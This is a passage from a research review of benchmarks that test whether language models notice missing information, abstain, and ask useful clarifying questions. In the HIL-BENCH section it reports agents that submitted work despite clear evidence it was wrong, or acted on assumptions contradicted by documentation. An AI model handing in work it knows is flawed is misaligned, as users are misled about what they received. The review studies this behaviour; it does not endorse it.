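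Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. Reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even on maths and science questions. When the researchers let s1.1, one of the reasoning models, reason for longer, it answered more of the complete problems correctly, but its abstention rate on incomplete ones stayed the same or fell. Both reasoning models expressed more uncertainty in their reasoning than in their final answers.

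Fan and colleagues found a similar pattern, with exceptions. On the school maths problems, GPT-4o abstained in 46.9% of cases and Gemini 1.5 in 54.5%, both well above DeepSeek-R1's rate. But OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, abstained in 55.7%, so reasoning training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at abstaining. A model can also learn to abstain less from another model's responses. When Fan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to incomplete problems, it began to write longer responses and abstain less.

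More recent models show the same weakness. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families. The reasoning versions were worse at abstaining, relative to how well they answered complete questions, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing. They typically identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning, then kept reasoning.

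People did better in the same study, and took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. But they first had to choose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", which makes their task closer to Su and Cardie's request for a verdict than to an ordinary conversation. They might also have guessed more often without that choice.

Reasoning can help a model act on what it notices when the action is to use a tool. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares how often models recognise that a task needs an outside tool with how often they call one. The ordinary version of Qwen3 235B recognised the need 43 percentage points more often than it called a tool. In the reasoning version, the gap was 2 points. A likely explanation is that reasoning training usually rewards correct answers, and a tool call helps the model reach an answer, while abstaining means giving up on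 one.

If so, different training should make models abstain more often when they notice missing information. Gu and colleagues trained their two models to write down whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it. The models then abstained in over 99% of the cases where they noticed something missing, but their accuracy on complete questions fell by 4–5 percentage points.

### What this means for the argument about prediction

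Models' activations distinguish complete maths problems from nearly identical ones with a missing fact, and their written reasoning changes sharply when a number is missing. For these problems, the claim that a next-token predictor has no notion of an incomplete task is therefore too strong. The evidence is weaker for requests like the Rosberg question, where the sentence is complete and the model already has a plausible answer. Several models could barely tell ambiguous questions of this kind from clear ones, and the best probe results may partly reflect how detailed the questions were.

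Nearly all these models had been through post-training, so their ability to notice gaps might not come from next-token prediction on ordinary text. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a base model and then after each stage of a public post-training recipe called Tülu 3. When the context lacked a necessary detail, the model abstained far less often after imitation training, perhaps because the example conversations included few such cases. This suggests that prediction alone had taught the base model to abstain in some of these cases. However, a base model may also fail to answer because it continues the text in some other way.

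A stopping rule also requires the model to recognise when it has enough information. Kamiński and colleagues wrote 423 conversations in which the user reveals one fact per turn, and applied the probes that had worked on single questions. In 74–98% of the conversations, these probes indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but so did a classifier that saw only the words in the user's messages. The messages therefore contain clues about when to stop, but it is unclear whether the models keep track of them.

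## Do models ask for the right information and stop when they have it?

Even when a model detects that information is missing and asks a question, the question may be useless, or the model may stop asking too early or too late. To measure this, researchers need problems where they know exactly which facts determine the answer, so most of these tests use puzzles, arithmetic and planning tasks instead of everyday requests.

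### Finding one missing fact

In QuestBench, a model never needs more than one question. Li and colleagues gave models a problem with a list of possible questions, and the model had to choose one whose answer would settle the problem. There are four kinds of problem:

- **Logic:** the model gets some facts about an imaginary person, Alice, and rules such as "anyone jittery and strange is stubborn". It must work out whether Alice has some other property.
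- **Planning:** the model knows only part of how some blocks are stacked and must find the shortest way to rearrange them.
- **Maths in words:** a school maths problem lacks a number that the answer depends on.
- **Maths in equations:** the same kind of problem appears as a set of equations.

| Model | Logic | Planning | Maths in words | Maths in equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 91.3% | 98.0% |
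| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 84.7% | 96.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 91.3% | 94.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1% | 19.8% | 77.8% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 86.8% | 96.7% |

The maths problems are much smaller, with an average of 3.5 variables, compared with 38 for logic and 46 for planning. But a simple program that searched up to ten steps deep found a right question for 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning ones. Telling the models to reason step by step raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score from 7.5% to 34.0% but lowered GPT-4o's from 24.5% to 16.4%.

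A model might choose the wrong question because the problem is too hard for it. To check this, Li and colleagues restored a missing fact to each problem and counted only the problems that each model could then solve. GPT-4o solved all 1,150 logic problems once they were complete, but had chosen a right question for only 27.4% of them.

However, this filter was too lenient for the logic problems. Each answer is true or false, and a model passed if it solved any one of several complete versions, so it could often pass by guessing. Gemma 2 2B, a very small model, passed on 1,101 problems although it almost never chose a right question. The planning results are more convincing because a whole plan is hard to guess. GPT-4o chose a right question 33.4% of the time on the planning problems it could solve.

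Li and colleagues also mixed complete and incomplete problems and let the models reply "not sure". On planning, 41.8% of the problems were incomplete, but GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answered "not sure" only 0.7–4.6% of the time. Models that were better at detecting incomplete problems were only slightly better at finding what was missing, with correlations between 0.09 and 0.29.

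### When several facts are missing

MT-InfoSeek, the benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests newer models and includes problems with up to four missing facts. It has 5,251 problems in five domains: logic, maths, gene regulation, medicine and the game 20 Questions. Many problems have several versions with different answers, making 9,006 tasks in total.

In the first of three tests, the model must say how many facts are missing. In the second, it must name them all at once. In the third, it must ask for one fact at a time and answer when it is ready. The researchers ran the first two tests on the logic problems.

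Every problem in this test was incomplete, and the models called only 0.6% of them complete. Without complete problems for comparison, this result doesn't show that the models could tell the two kinds apart. They were much worse at judging how much was missing. GPT-5 correctly counted the missing facts in 93.5% of problems with one missing fact, 50.0% with two and 25.5% with three. When two facts were missing, the models guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

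Naming the missing facts was harder still. Qwen3.5 35B solved 99–100% of the logic problems once it had the facts. When asked to name the missing facts, it gave exactly the right set for 23.5% of problems with one missing fact, 3.0% with two and 6.5% with three. Telling it how many were missing raised these figures to 35.0%, 14.5% and 10.0%. These results are better evidence than the QuestBench filter that a model can solve a problem but fail to identify what information is missing, because guessing would not get 99% of true-or-false questions right.

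Models did much better when they could ask one question at a time, up to a limit of ten. In the table, a model "had enough" if the facts it had collected settled the answer, whether or not it then answered correctly. It "asked extra questions" if it kept asking after that. In the rest of the cases where it had enough, it stopped exactly on time.

| Model | Had enough, 1 fact missing | Had enough, 2 missing | Had enough, 3 missing | Asked extra questions, 3 missing | Stopped on time, 3 missing |
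|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100.0% | 97.5% | 95.5% | 81.5% | 14.0% |
| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning | 97.8% | 94.0% | 90.3% | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 90.8% | 85.8% | 79.0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 96.8% | 84.3% | 75.8% | 66.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.5% | 60.3% | 40.5% | 27.0% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.3% | 61.0% | 38.0% | 29.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71.0% | 49.0% | 27.5% | 23.3% | 4.2% |

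Huang and colleagues conclude that models stop before they have enough information. This is true of the two Gemini models and Qwen3 30B. Gemini 3 Flash averaged only 2.8 questions when three facts were missing. But GPT-5 usually kept asking after it could have worked out the answer. None of the 15 models tested stopped on time in more than 14% of the tasks with three missing facts.

The instructions told the models that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask before answering, so a model that stopped too soon did so despite a warning. Without the warning, Qwen3 4B had enough information 14 percentage points less often, while GPT-5 mini hardly changed. The instructions also told models to ask as few questions as possible, but extra questions carried no penalty, so a model unsure of its own logic might reasonably ask one more to check.

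### Stopping on other kinds of problem

Whether a model stops asking questions at the right point can depend on the kind of problem. GPT-5 mini asked extra questions in 79% of the hardest logic tasks but was perfect on a set of maths problems written as equations. When four numbers were missing, it asked for exactly four every time and then answered correctly.

The ranking reversed on the gene problems. In these, the model gets rules for how genes switch one another on and off, and asks for the starting states of particular genes until it can predict one gene's final state. With four facts missing, GPT-5 asked 2.9 questions on average and had enough information in 51.5% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 3.9 and had enough in 90.5%, although it was one of the worst models at stopping on logic problems.

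The models seem to have separate skills for these problems rather than a general rule for when to stop, which would probably make their results more consistent. Their performance seems to depend on how easily they can work out what follows from the facts. The missing numbers in a short set of equations are easy to spot, but in the logic problems the model may have to follow a long chain of rules before it can tell that the answer is settled.

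### Why final accuracy misleads

Gemini 3 Flash had enough information for only 40.5% of the logic tasks with three missing facts but answered 67.5% of them correctly. Guessing explains the difference, because each logic problem has one version where the answer is true and one where it is false, so a guess is right half the time. If the model answered correctly whenever it had enough information and guessed otherwise, it would score 40.5% plus half of 59.5%, or about 70%.

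Medical benchmarks have the same weakness. In MediQ, an earlier benchmark, a model sees part of a patient's case and can ask for more before choosing a diagnosis or treatment from a list. Huang and colleagues gave Qwen3 30B only the initial information and told it not to ask anything. It still chose correctly 58–69% of the time on the benchmark's three sets of cases, compared with 86–91% when it had the full case. Even perfect questions could therefore raise its score by only 22–28 percentage points.

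This is why MT-InfoSeek records whether a model had enough information separately from whether it answered correctly. The difference also matters to users, because a patient who gets the right advice from a lucky guess may get the wrong advice next time.

### One question at a time

A model that may ask four questions could ask them all in one message, or ask one, read the reply and then choose the next. On the logic and gene problems, Huang and colleagues found that spreading the same number of questions over more messages often worked better. This is probably because the model can learn from one reply which fact matters next. But asking one question at a time means the user has to reply four times instead of once.

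Spreading the questions out also gives a model more chances to stop too soon. On the simpler set of maths problems, gpt-oss-120B at medium reasoning had to ask for missing numbers one at a time. When four were missing, it asked for 2.4 on average and had enough information in 60.1% of cases, even though the problems were easy.

A useless first question usually did little harm if the second was useful. The researchers compared logic tasks where the model's first question was useful with those where the first was useless but the second was useful. For 12 of the 14 models, the share of tasks that ended with enough information differed between the two groups by at most 5 percentage points. But the comparison leaves out tasks where the first two questions were both useless, so it shows that models can recover from a bad start, not that they usually do.

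A model's reasoning before its first question gave some indication of whether it would recover. Models did better when more of the facts they considered asking about were ones they needed. General remarks such as "I need more information" did not predict success. This fits the QuestBench finding that noticing that a fact is missing and identifying it are largely separate abilities.

Persistence mattered more as problems got harder. With one fact missing, the models that asked good questions early tended to do best. With three missing, asking good questions early no longer predicted how well a model did, but performance correlated with the number of questions asked (0.66).

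Huang and colleagues then tested whether they could fix early stopping. On logic problems with three missing facts, they rejected any answer that came before the third question. Qwen3 30B then had enough information in 53.2% of tasks, up from 27.5%. GPT-5 mini, which seldom stopped early, showed no clear change. Even with the rule, Qwen3 30B ended nearly half its tasks without enough information, so it was also choosing the wrong questions. The rule also requires knowing how many facts are missing, which is rarely possible in an ordinary chat.

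### The order of questions in clinical cases

In some tasks, the answer to one question determines what to ask next. Huang and colleagues give the example of a 35-year-old with pain in the arm or hand. The model asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. The model asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and the patient says no. It then asks whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends. The patient says yes, which suggests trigger finger. If the pain had been worst in the forearm, the question about cold fingers would have been pointless.

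The clinical part of MT-InfoSeek uses 59 decision trees of this kind from textbooks and guidelines. It hides the last few findings on a path through a tree and gives the model a list of possible questions, including irrelevant ones from other trees. With three findings hidden, Gemini 3 Flash reached the right recommendation in 77.8% of cases, GPT-5 in 67.3% and GPT-5 mini in 55.7%.

The table shows how GPT-5 mini's accuracy in these cases varied with what it asked and in what order.

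| Findings it collected | Asked in the tree's order | Asked in another order |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 82.0% of 61 cases | 61.7% of 60 cases |
| Only some | 52.9% of 210 cases | 25.8% of 31 cases |

Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model eventually gets every finding. It isn't obvious why the order should matter, since the model ends up with the same findings either way. More likely, a model that has learned how doctors approach a problem will both ask in the right order and interpret the findings correctly.

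Another of their experiments supports this. When they gave GPT-5 mini all 59 decision trees to consult, its accuracy rose from 55.7% to 88.4%. With that medical knowledge available, the order in which it collected findings made much less difference. In the cases where it collected all three findings, it was right 97.9% of the time when it followed the tree's order and 93.3% when it didn't, although it departed from the order in only 15 cases.

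The trees also helped the model choose questions. It collected all three findings in a third of cases without them and in about 70% with them. The researchers call this a favourable test because the trees used the same wording as the tasks. In the remaining cases, the model missed at least one finding even though the prompt included the instructions for reaching it.

### Twenty Questions

In 20 Questions, the model writes its own yes-or-no questions, whereas in the other domains it can only ask about certain facts. It has 20 turns to identify a hidden animal, place, food or object. GPT-5 mini answers the questions, and can also reply that something is only partly true or that the question doesn't apply.

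| Model | Everyday animals, places, foods and objects | Wider set of objects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.1% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.9% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 22.5% | 13.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B, medium reasoning | 17.1% | 11.0% |

These scores are low for a game with so many turns. For the everyday set, the researchers measured progress against a list of 405 possibilities. Nine questions that each halved the remaining possibilities would identify any one of them, since 2⁹ is 512. But the models didn't have the list, and few natural questions split the possibilities so evenly. GPT-5's questions removed about 20% of the remaining uncertainty on average.

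The models made quick progress at first, with questions such as whether the thing is alive, but then had trouble telling the last few similar candidates apart. Some also stopped taking earlier answers into account. In one game, Qwen3 4B had good evidence that the answer was a kind of bear, then went back to candidates that it should have ruled out.

On the everyday set, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini asked almost equally informative questions, but GPT-5 won 54.1% of its games and GPT-5 mini won 42.3%. Huang and colleagues also gave several models the same finished dialogues and had them guess the answer. Stronger models guessed correctly more often, so some of the failures came from how the models used the replies.

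### Success at what cost?

MT-InfoSeek treats every question as free. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, introduced RegretBench, which scores a whole dialogue and subtracts points for the text the model writes:

reward = success − cost − penalties

Success is 1 if the model identifies what the user meant and 0 if not. One penalty grows with the number of tokens in the model's messages. Others apply when the model asks a question that doesn't help, asks one the user has already answered, or fails to give an answer within the limit of five questions.

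Regret is the difference between this reward and that of a reference planner, a program that knows the possible meanings and which questions would distinguish them. Ta and colleagues divide regret by the difference between the planner's reward and the reward for answering immediately. This normalised regret is 0 for a model that does as well as the planner and 1 for a model that does no better than answering immediately.

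One of their examples is the question "Where is the City-County Building?", which could refer to buildings in several cities. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that there are four equally likely cities, and that the penalty is 0.03 for each ordinary message and 0.10 for a redundant question.

| What the model does | Success | Cost and penalties | Reward | Regret | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
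| Asks "Which city?", then answers | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks "Which city?", asks the user to confirm the city, then answers | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Guesses immediately | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Asks "Which city?" and answers, in messages 30 times as long | 1.00 | 1.80 | −0.80 | 1.74 | 2.42 |

The long-winded model always finds the right building but scores worse than a model that guesses. Something similar happened in the real tests, which used ambiguous factual questions and a cooperative simulated user.

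| Model | Success | Questions asked | Cost | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.1 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.2 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning off | 75.4% | 1.2 | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.1 | 4.58 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 succeeded equally often, but Scout asked nearly twice as many questions and incurred more penalties. By this measure, Scout did barely better than guessing. K2-Think V2 succeeded almost as often as DeepSeek V4 Flash but had by far the worst score. It asked about three and a half times as many questions, but its cost was more than 40 times as high, so most of that cost came from the length of its output.

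RegretBench measures the user's trouble imperfectly, because it can count five short questions as less trouble than one long one, although most people would find the five more annoying. It also scores a wrong answer as 0, which treats it as harmless. If the benchmark penalized mistakes more heavily, as would suit medical questions, a cautious model that asks more could outscore a brief one. The results also don't show whether models refrain from asking when a request is clear, because Ta and colleagues kept only requests that need clarification.

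The models asked more questions when users were less helpful, but they didn't succeed more often. With vague users, Qwen 3.5 Flash asked 2.0 questions per dialogue instead of 1.1, and its success rate fell from 71% to 67%. With users who sometimes contradicted themselves, it asked 2.3 and did no better. Llama 4 Maverick also asked more, and its success rate barely changed. In a separate test on product recommendations, the three models had normalised regrets of 0.99, 1.07 and 2.01, so their questions brought no overall benefit over recommending something immediately.

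### Which missing facts would change the decision?

A question can also be relevant to a task and still make no difference to what the model should do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell such questions from useful ones. Its benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. The model gets a short request and incomplete records. An operator, played by a person or another model, knows what has changed today.

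In one task, the model has to plan a morning's rides with two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as the time vehicle 1 must return, but the operator knows that today it must be back by 10:00. The operator also knows that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. The two facts sound equally important, but only the one about vehicle 1 changes the best plan. Tang and colleagues call the other fact a "twin" and use such pairs to test whether a model chooses its questions well.

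A solver, a program that finds the best possible plan, calculates how much each fact matters. It gives every plan a loss between 0, for the best plan, and 1, for a plan that nobody could carry out. The regret of not knowing fact h is then:

regret(h) = min over plans x of max{ loss of x without h, loss of x with h }

The regret of not knowing a fact is the loss from the safest plan, the one that does least badly in its worse case. If the same plan is best whatever the fact turns out to be, the regret is 0, even if the fact is bad news. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but doesn't change the best recipe. The price of maltose does change the recipe, and not knowing it has a regret of 0.093.

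The regret also depends on what else the model knows. Not knowing vehicle 1's return time has a regret of 0.353 for a model with only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other facts. The regret of not knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises from 0 to 0.141. Like the position of one hall-light switch, the limit is worth knowing only alongside other facts.

Tang and colleagues tested four models with a simulated operator adjusted to reply more like a real person. When the models received all the facts at the start, 5–28% of their initial plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask for them. The models could evidently make good plans but did not get the information they needed.

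The models also chose their questions poorly. They uncovered 39–52% of the facts that would change the plan and 32–41% of the paired facts that wouldn't. Choosing questions without regard to the plan would uncover both kinds about equally often, so the models did only slightly better than that.

The task may be harder than it would be in practice because the operator answers only questions about specific objects. "Are there any other constraints?" gets no useful reply, since otherwise a model could get every fact with one question. A real dispatcher might well answer that question, though perhaps not completely.

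Real people also left out important facts. Tang and colleagues collected 79 sessions with 19 human operators and found that 43% of the operators' replies to an incorrect plan omitted the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated user. Tests with such simulated users may therefore overstate how easily models can recover from a bad guess.

Even so, rejecting bad plans helped. In the sessions with human operators, 32.9% of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's initial plans were impossible to carry out. This fell to 7.6% when the operators could reject a plan and the model could revise it up to twice. Catching bad plans this way requires someone to check them before the vehicles leave.

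## Do AI agents ask before acting on incomplete instructions?

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to read files, run programs or change things. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex edit a developer's code in response to an instruction. The human operators in Tang and colleagues' study could reject a bad plan before the vehicles left, but an agent often starts work before anyone has seen a plan.

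An agent that works in steps can look for missing information instead of asking or guessing. If a developer reports a bug without naming the file, the agent can search for the file, and asking would waste the developer's time. Other gaps in the instructions appear only after the work has begun. An agent asked to count "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database may have to explore the database before it can tell that nothing there defines "quick".

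A wrong assumption also wastes more work the longer it goes uncorrected. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Correcting the agent afterwards may not solve the problem. *Position* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a "clarification spiral" in which the user rejects the result and explains further, but the next attempt contains a different misunderstanding.

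### Telling vague tasks from complete ones

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. These come from a benchmark called SWE-Bench Verified, whose human reviewers had judged each report detailed enough to act on. GPT-4o rewrote every report as a short summary that described the general problem but left out details such as error messages and code samples. The researchers then compared three settings:

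- The agent got the full report.
- The agent got the summary and could not ask anything.
- The agent got the summary and had to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o, who had the full report.

All six models solved more tasks when they asked questions than when they had only the summary, by up to 74%. With questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved about 80% as many tasks as they did with the full report, compared with 61% for Claude Sonnet 4, 59% for DeepSeek-V2 and 54% for Llama 3.1 70B. In one exchange, the summary mentioned only that "a method" failed on a certain kind of input. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked which method, and the user named it.

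The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which the agents could have found out for themselves. DeepSeek-V2 solved 13% of tasks when it asked which ones and 5% when it didn't. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 47% and 44%. This suggests that such questions become less useful as agents get better at searching code, though the models may have asked them on different kinds of task. Claude Sonnet 4 asked four questions on average and Qwen 3 Coder asked six, because Claude explored the code first and asked about what it couldn't find there.

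In a separate experiment, each agent got either the full report or the summary and could choose whether to ask questions. A neutral prompt told the agent to ask if anything was unclear. A stronger prompt told it that success depended on having all the relevant details.

| Model | Asked about summaries, neutral prompt | Asked about full reports, neutral prompt | Asked about summaries, strong prompt | Asked about full reports, strong prompt |
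|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only the two Claude Sonnet models distinguished vague tasks from complete ones well under any prompt. Llama asked about both equally often, and Qwen 3 Coder never asked. These are poor results for an easy test, since the summaries were vaguer than most of real users' incomplete reports. However, the researchers counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that searched the code for longer before asking would count as not asking.

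Some models also solved vague tasks by guessing correctly. Qwen 3 Coder worked out what was wrong with a program's handling of two-digit years by recalling internet standards. It may have a good knowledge of programming, or it may have seen the tasks in training. If it had seen them, the results would make asking look less useful than it is.

### Gaps that appear during the work

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built the 300 tasks in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* from existing benchmarks, half of them in coding and half in writing database queries. They avoided SWE-Bench Verified because leading models had memorised many of its problems. Human experts edited each task to contain "blockers", usually three to five. Of these, 42% were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names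 southern ones.

To pass a task, an agent must resolve every blocker by asking a simulated person questions. If a question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing fact. Otherwise, it receives the words "irrelevant question".

Agents discover many blockers only by exploring. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the written task. A model that asks all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the blockers.

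The benchmark's main score, Ask-F1, combines two measures:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. If it had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would have been 80%.

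In the table, a model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Tasks passed | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21% | 23% | 42% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15% | 62% | 29% | 40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
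| Grok 4.20 | 8% | 19% | 28% | 23% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 7% | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had the facts. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 91% of the database tasks and 69% of the coding tasks when every blocker was resolved in advance, but only 39% and 9% when it had to ask. The lower pass rates understate how good the questions were, because an agent had to resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four blockers would resolve all four in only 13% of attempts.

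GPT-5.5 resolved twice as large a share of the blockers as GPT-5.4 and passed 32% of the coding tasks, up from 1%. It still missed nearly half the blockers.

Trinh and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort more than 3,600 failures by cause and found that the causes differed between models. When GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed, they had usually acted on a wrong assumption without detecting that information was missing. In one task, the documentation stated that a column on economic resilience didn't exist in the database, and GPT-5.4 wrote a query that used it anyway.

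Claude Opus 4.6 was better at noticing problems but didn't always act on them, like the reasoning models that noticed a missing number and answered anyway. It sometimes submitted a result after concluding that the task was impossible. In one category of failure on the database tasks, it submitted work in 40% of cases despite clear evidence that the work was wrong, even though it could have asked for help. That category contained only 20 cases.

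Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per task about the databases, but many were too broad and only 36% were relevant. Some of the others may have been reasonable, because the simulated person rejects any question that doesn't target a listed blocker. It also gives only one answer to a question that covers two.

### Training an agent to find blockers

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. They trained one version on 120 database tasks and another on 120 coding tasks, then tested them on 30 new tasks of each kind. The model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it earned up to 1 more point, depending on the share of blockers it had found.

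With four blockers, a question that finds a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. This encourages the model to ask even when it is far from sure the question will help, but not to ask without limit. The reward gives no points for completing the task.

Both versions nevertheless passed more tasks after training. Their questions were more often relevant and they found more blockers, so they had not just learned to ask more questions. The version trained on databases also improved at coding tasks, and the version trained on coding improved at database tasks, though these gains were smaller.

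The researchers conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty it can't resolve alone. The transfer supports this, but both kinds of task used the same question tool and always contained blockers, so a model could do well by learning to expect gaps in every task. The experiment included no complete tasks, so it didn't test whether the model would refrain from asking questions when nothing was missing.

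### Which omissions are harmless?

An agent that asked about every gap would interrupt people for facts it doesn't need. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, identified such facts by experiment. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks that agents could otherwise do or mostly do, ran agents on the result several times, and sorted the omissions by what happened:

- **Outcome-critical:** every attempt failed.
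- **Divergent:** some attempts succeeded, but the results varied.
- **Benign:** the agents reliably succeeded anyway.

They discarded cases in which the omission left a different but valid task. For example, "Find all users" is a complete request even if the original was "Find all users aged 18 to 34".

The table shows the share of tasks that models passed on one of three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas, where agents use tools such as databases and search services. Each cell gives the pass rate without a tool for asking the user, then with one.

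| Model | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 70% | 73% → 77% | 90% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 76% | 53% → 63% | 95% → 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8% → 64% | 57% → 70% | 90% → 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% → 52% | 77% → 87% | 95% → 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% → 52% | 67% → 67% | 100% → 95% |

The low scores in the first column are partly a result of task selection, since Pu and colleagues chose those tasks because agents failed them. The improvement from asking is more informative. It was large for outcome-critical omissions and small or absent for the rest, so most of it came from half the tasks.

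Missing background, such as the meaning of a company's jargon, did the least harm. Models still passed 75–92% of those tasks, although there were only about a dozen such tasks. When the goal, a rule or the source of the data was missing, they passed 31–49%. It also matters whether the agent can find the missing fact itself. It may find the name of an input file by listing a folder, but that won't tell it what the user wants to call the output file.

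Pu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash did worse on a set of office tasks when information was vague than when it was missing. It passed 29.6% of the tasks when they deleted information, and 19.2% when they replaced the same kind of information with phrases such as "the file". They suggest that a vague phrase leads the agent to make a confident assumption, while a deletion may alert it that something is missing.

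An omission can be critical for one model and not for another. On 31 coding tasks with outcome-critical omissions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 45% without asking and GPT-5.2 passed none. With the question tool, GPT-5.2 passed 71% and Claude passed 48%. Across all the coding tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of its attempts, compared with 11% for Claude.

Pu and colleagues also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's time. Over 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked 266 questions when told that the user was waiting to help, and 124 when told that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. The 124 questions still produced about two-thirds as much improvement in partial task scores (16.7 percentage points compared with 25.6), so many of the extra questions must have added little.

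### When does an answer still help?

Gulati and colleagues used 84 of the incomplete tasks from LHAW to test how the timing of an answer affects its value. The agents could not ask for the missing fact. A user message, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format," supplied it at a set point, measured relative to the number of steps the same model needed when it had all the facts.

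They expected late answers to be worth less, because the agent would already have built on a wrong assumption. They wrote this as a limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(t) is the value of an answer that arrives at point t, and C(t) is the share of the work so far that depends on the missing fact. The formula assumes that the agent can't undo this work.

The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. "Input" means where to find the data or files, and "constraint" means a rule or limit the result must meet.

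| Missing information | Never supplied | After 10% | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Known from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, coding | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, coding | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |
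| Constraint, coding | 56% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 81% |

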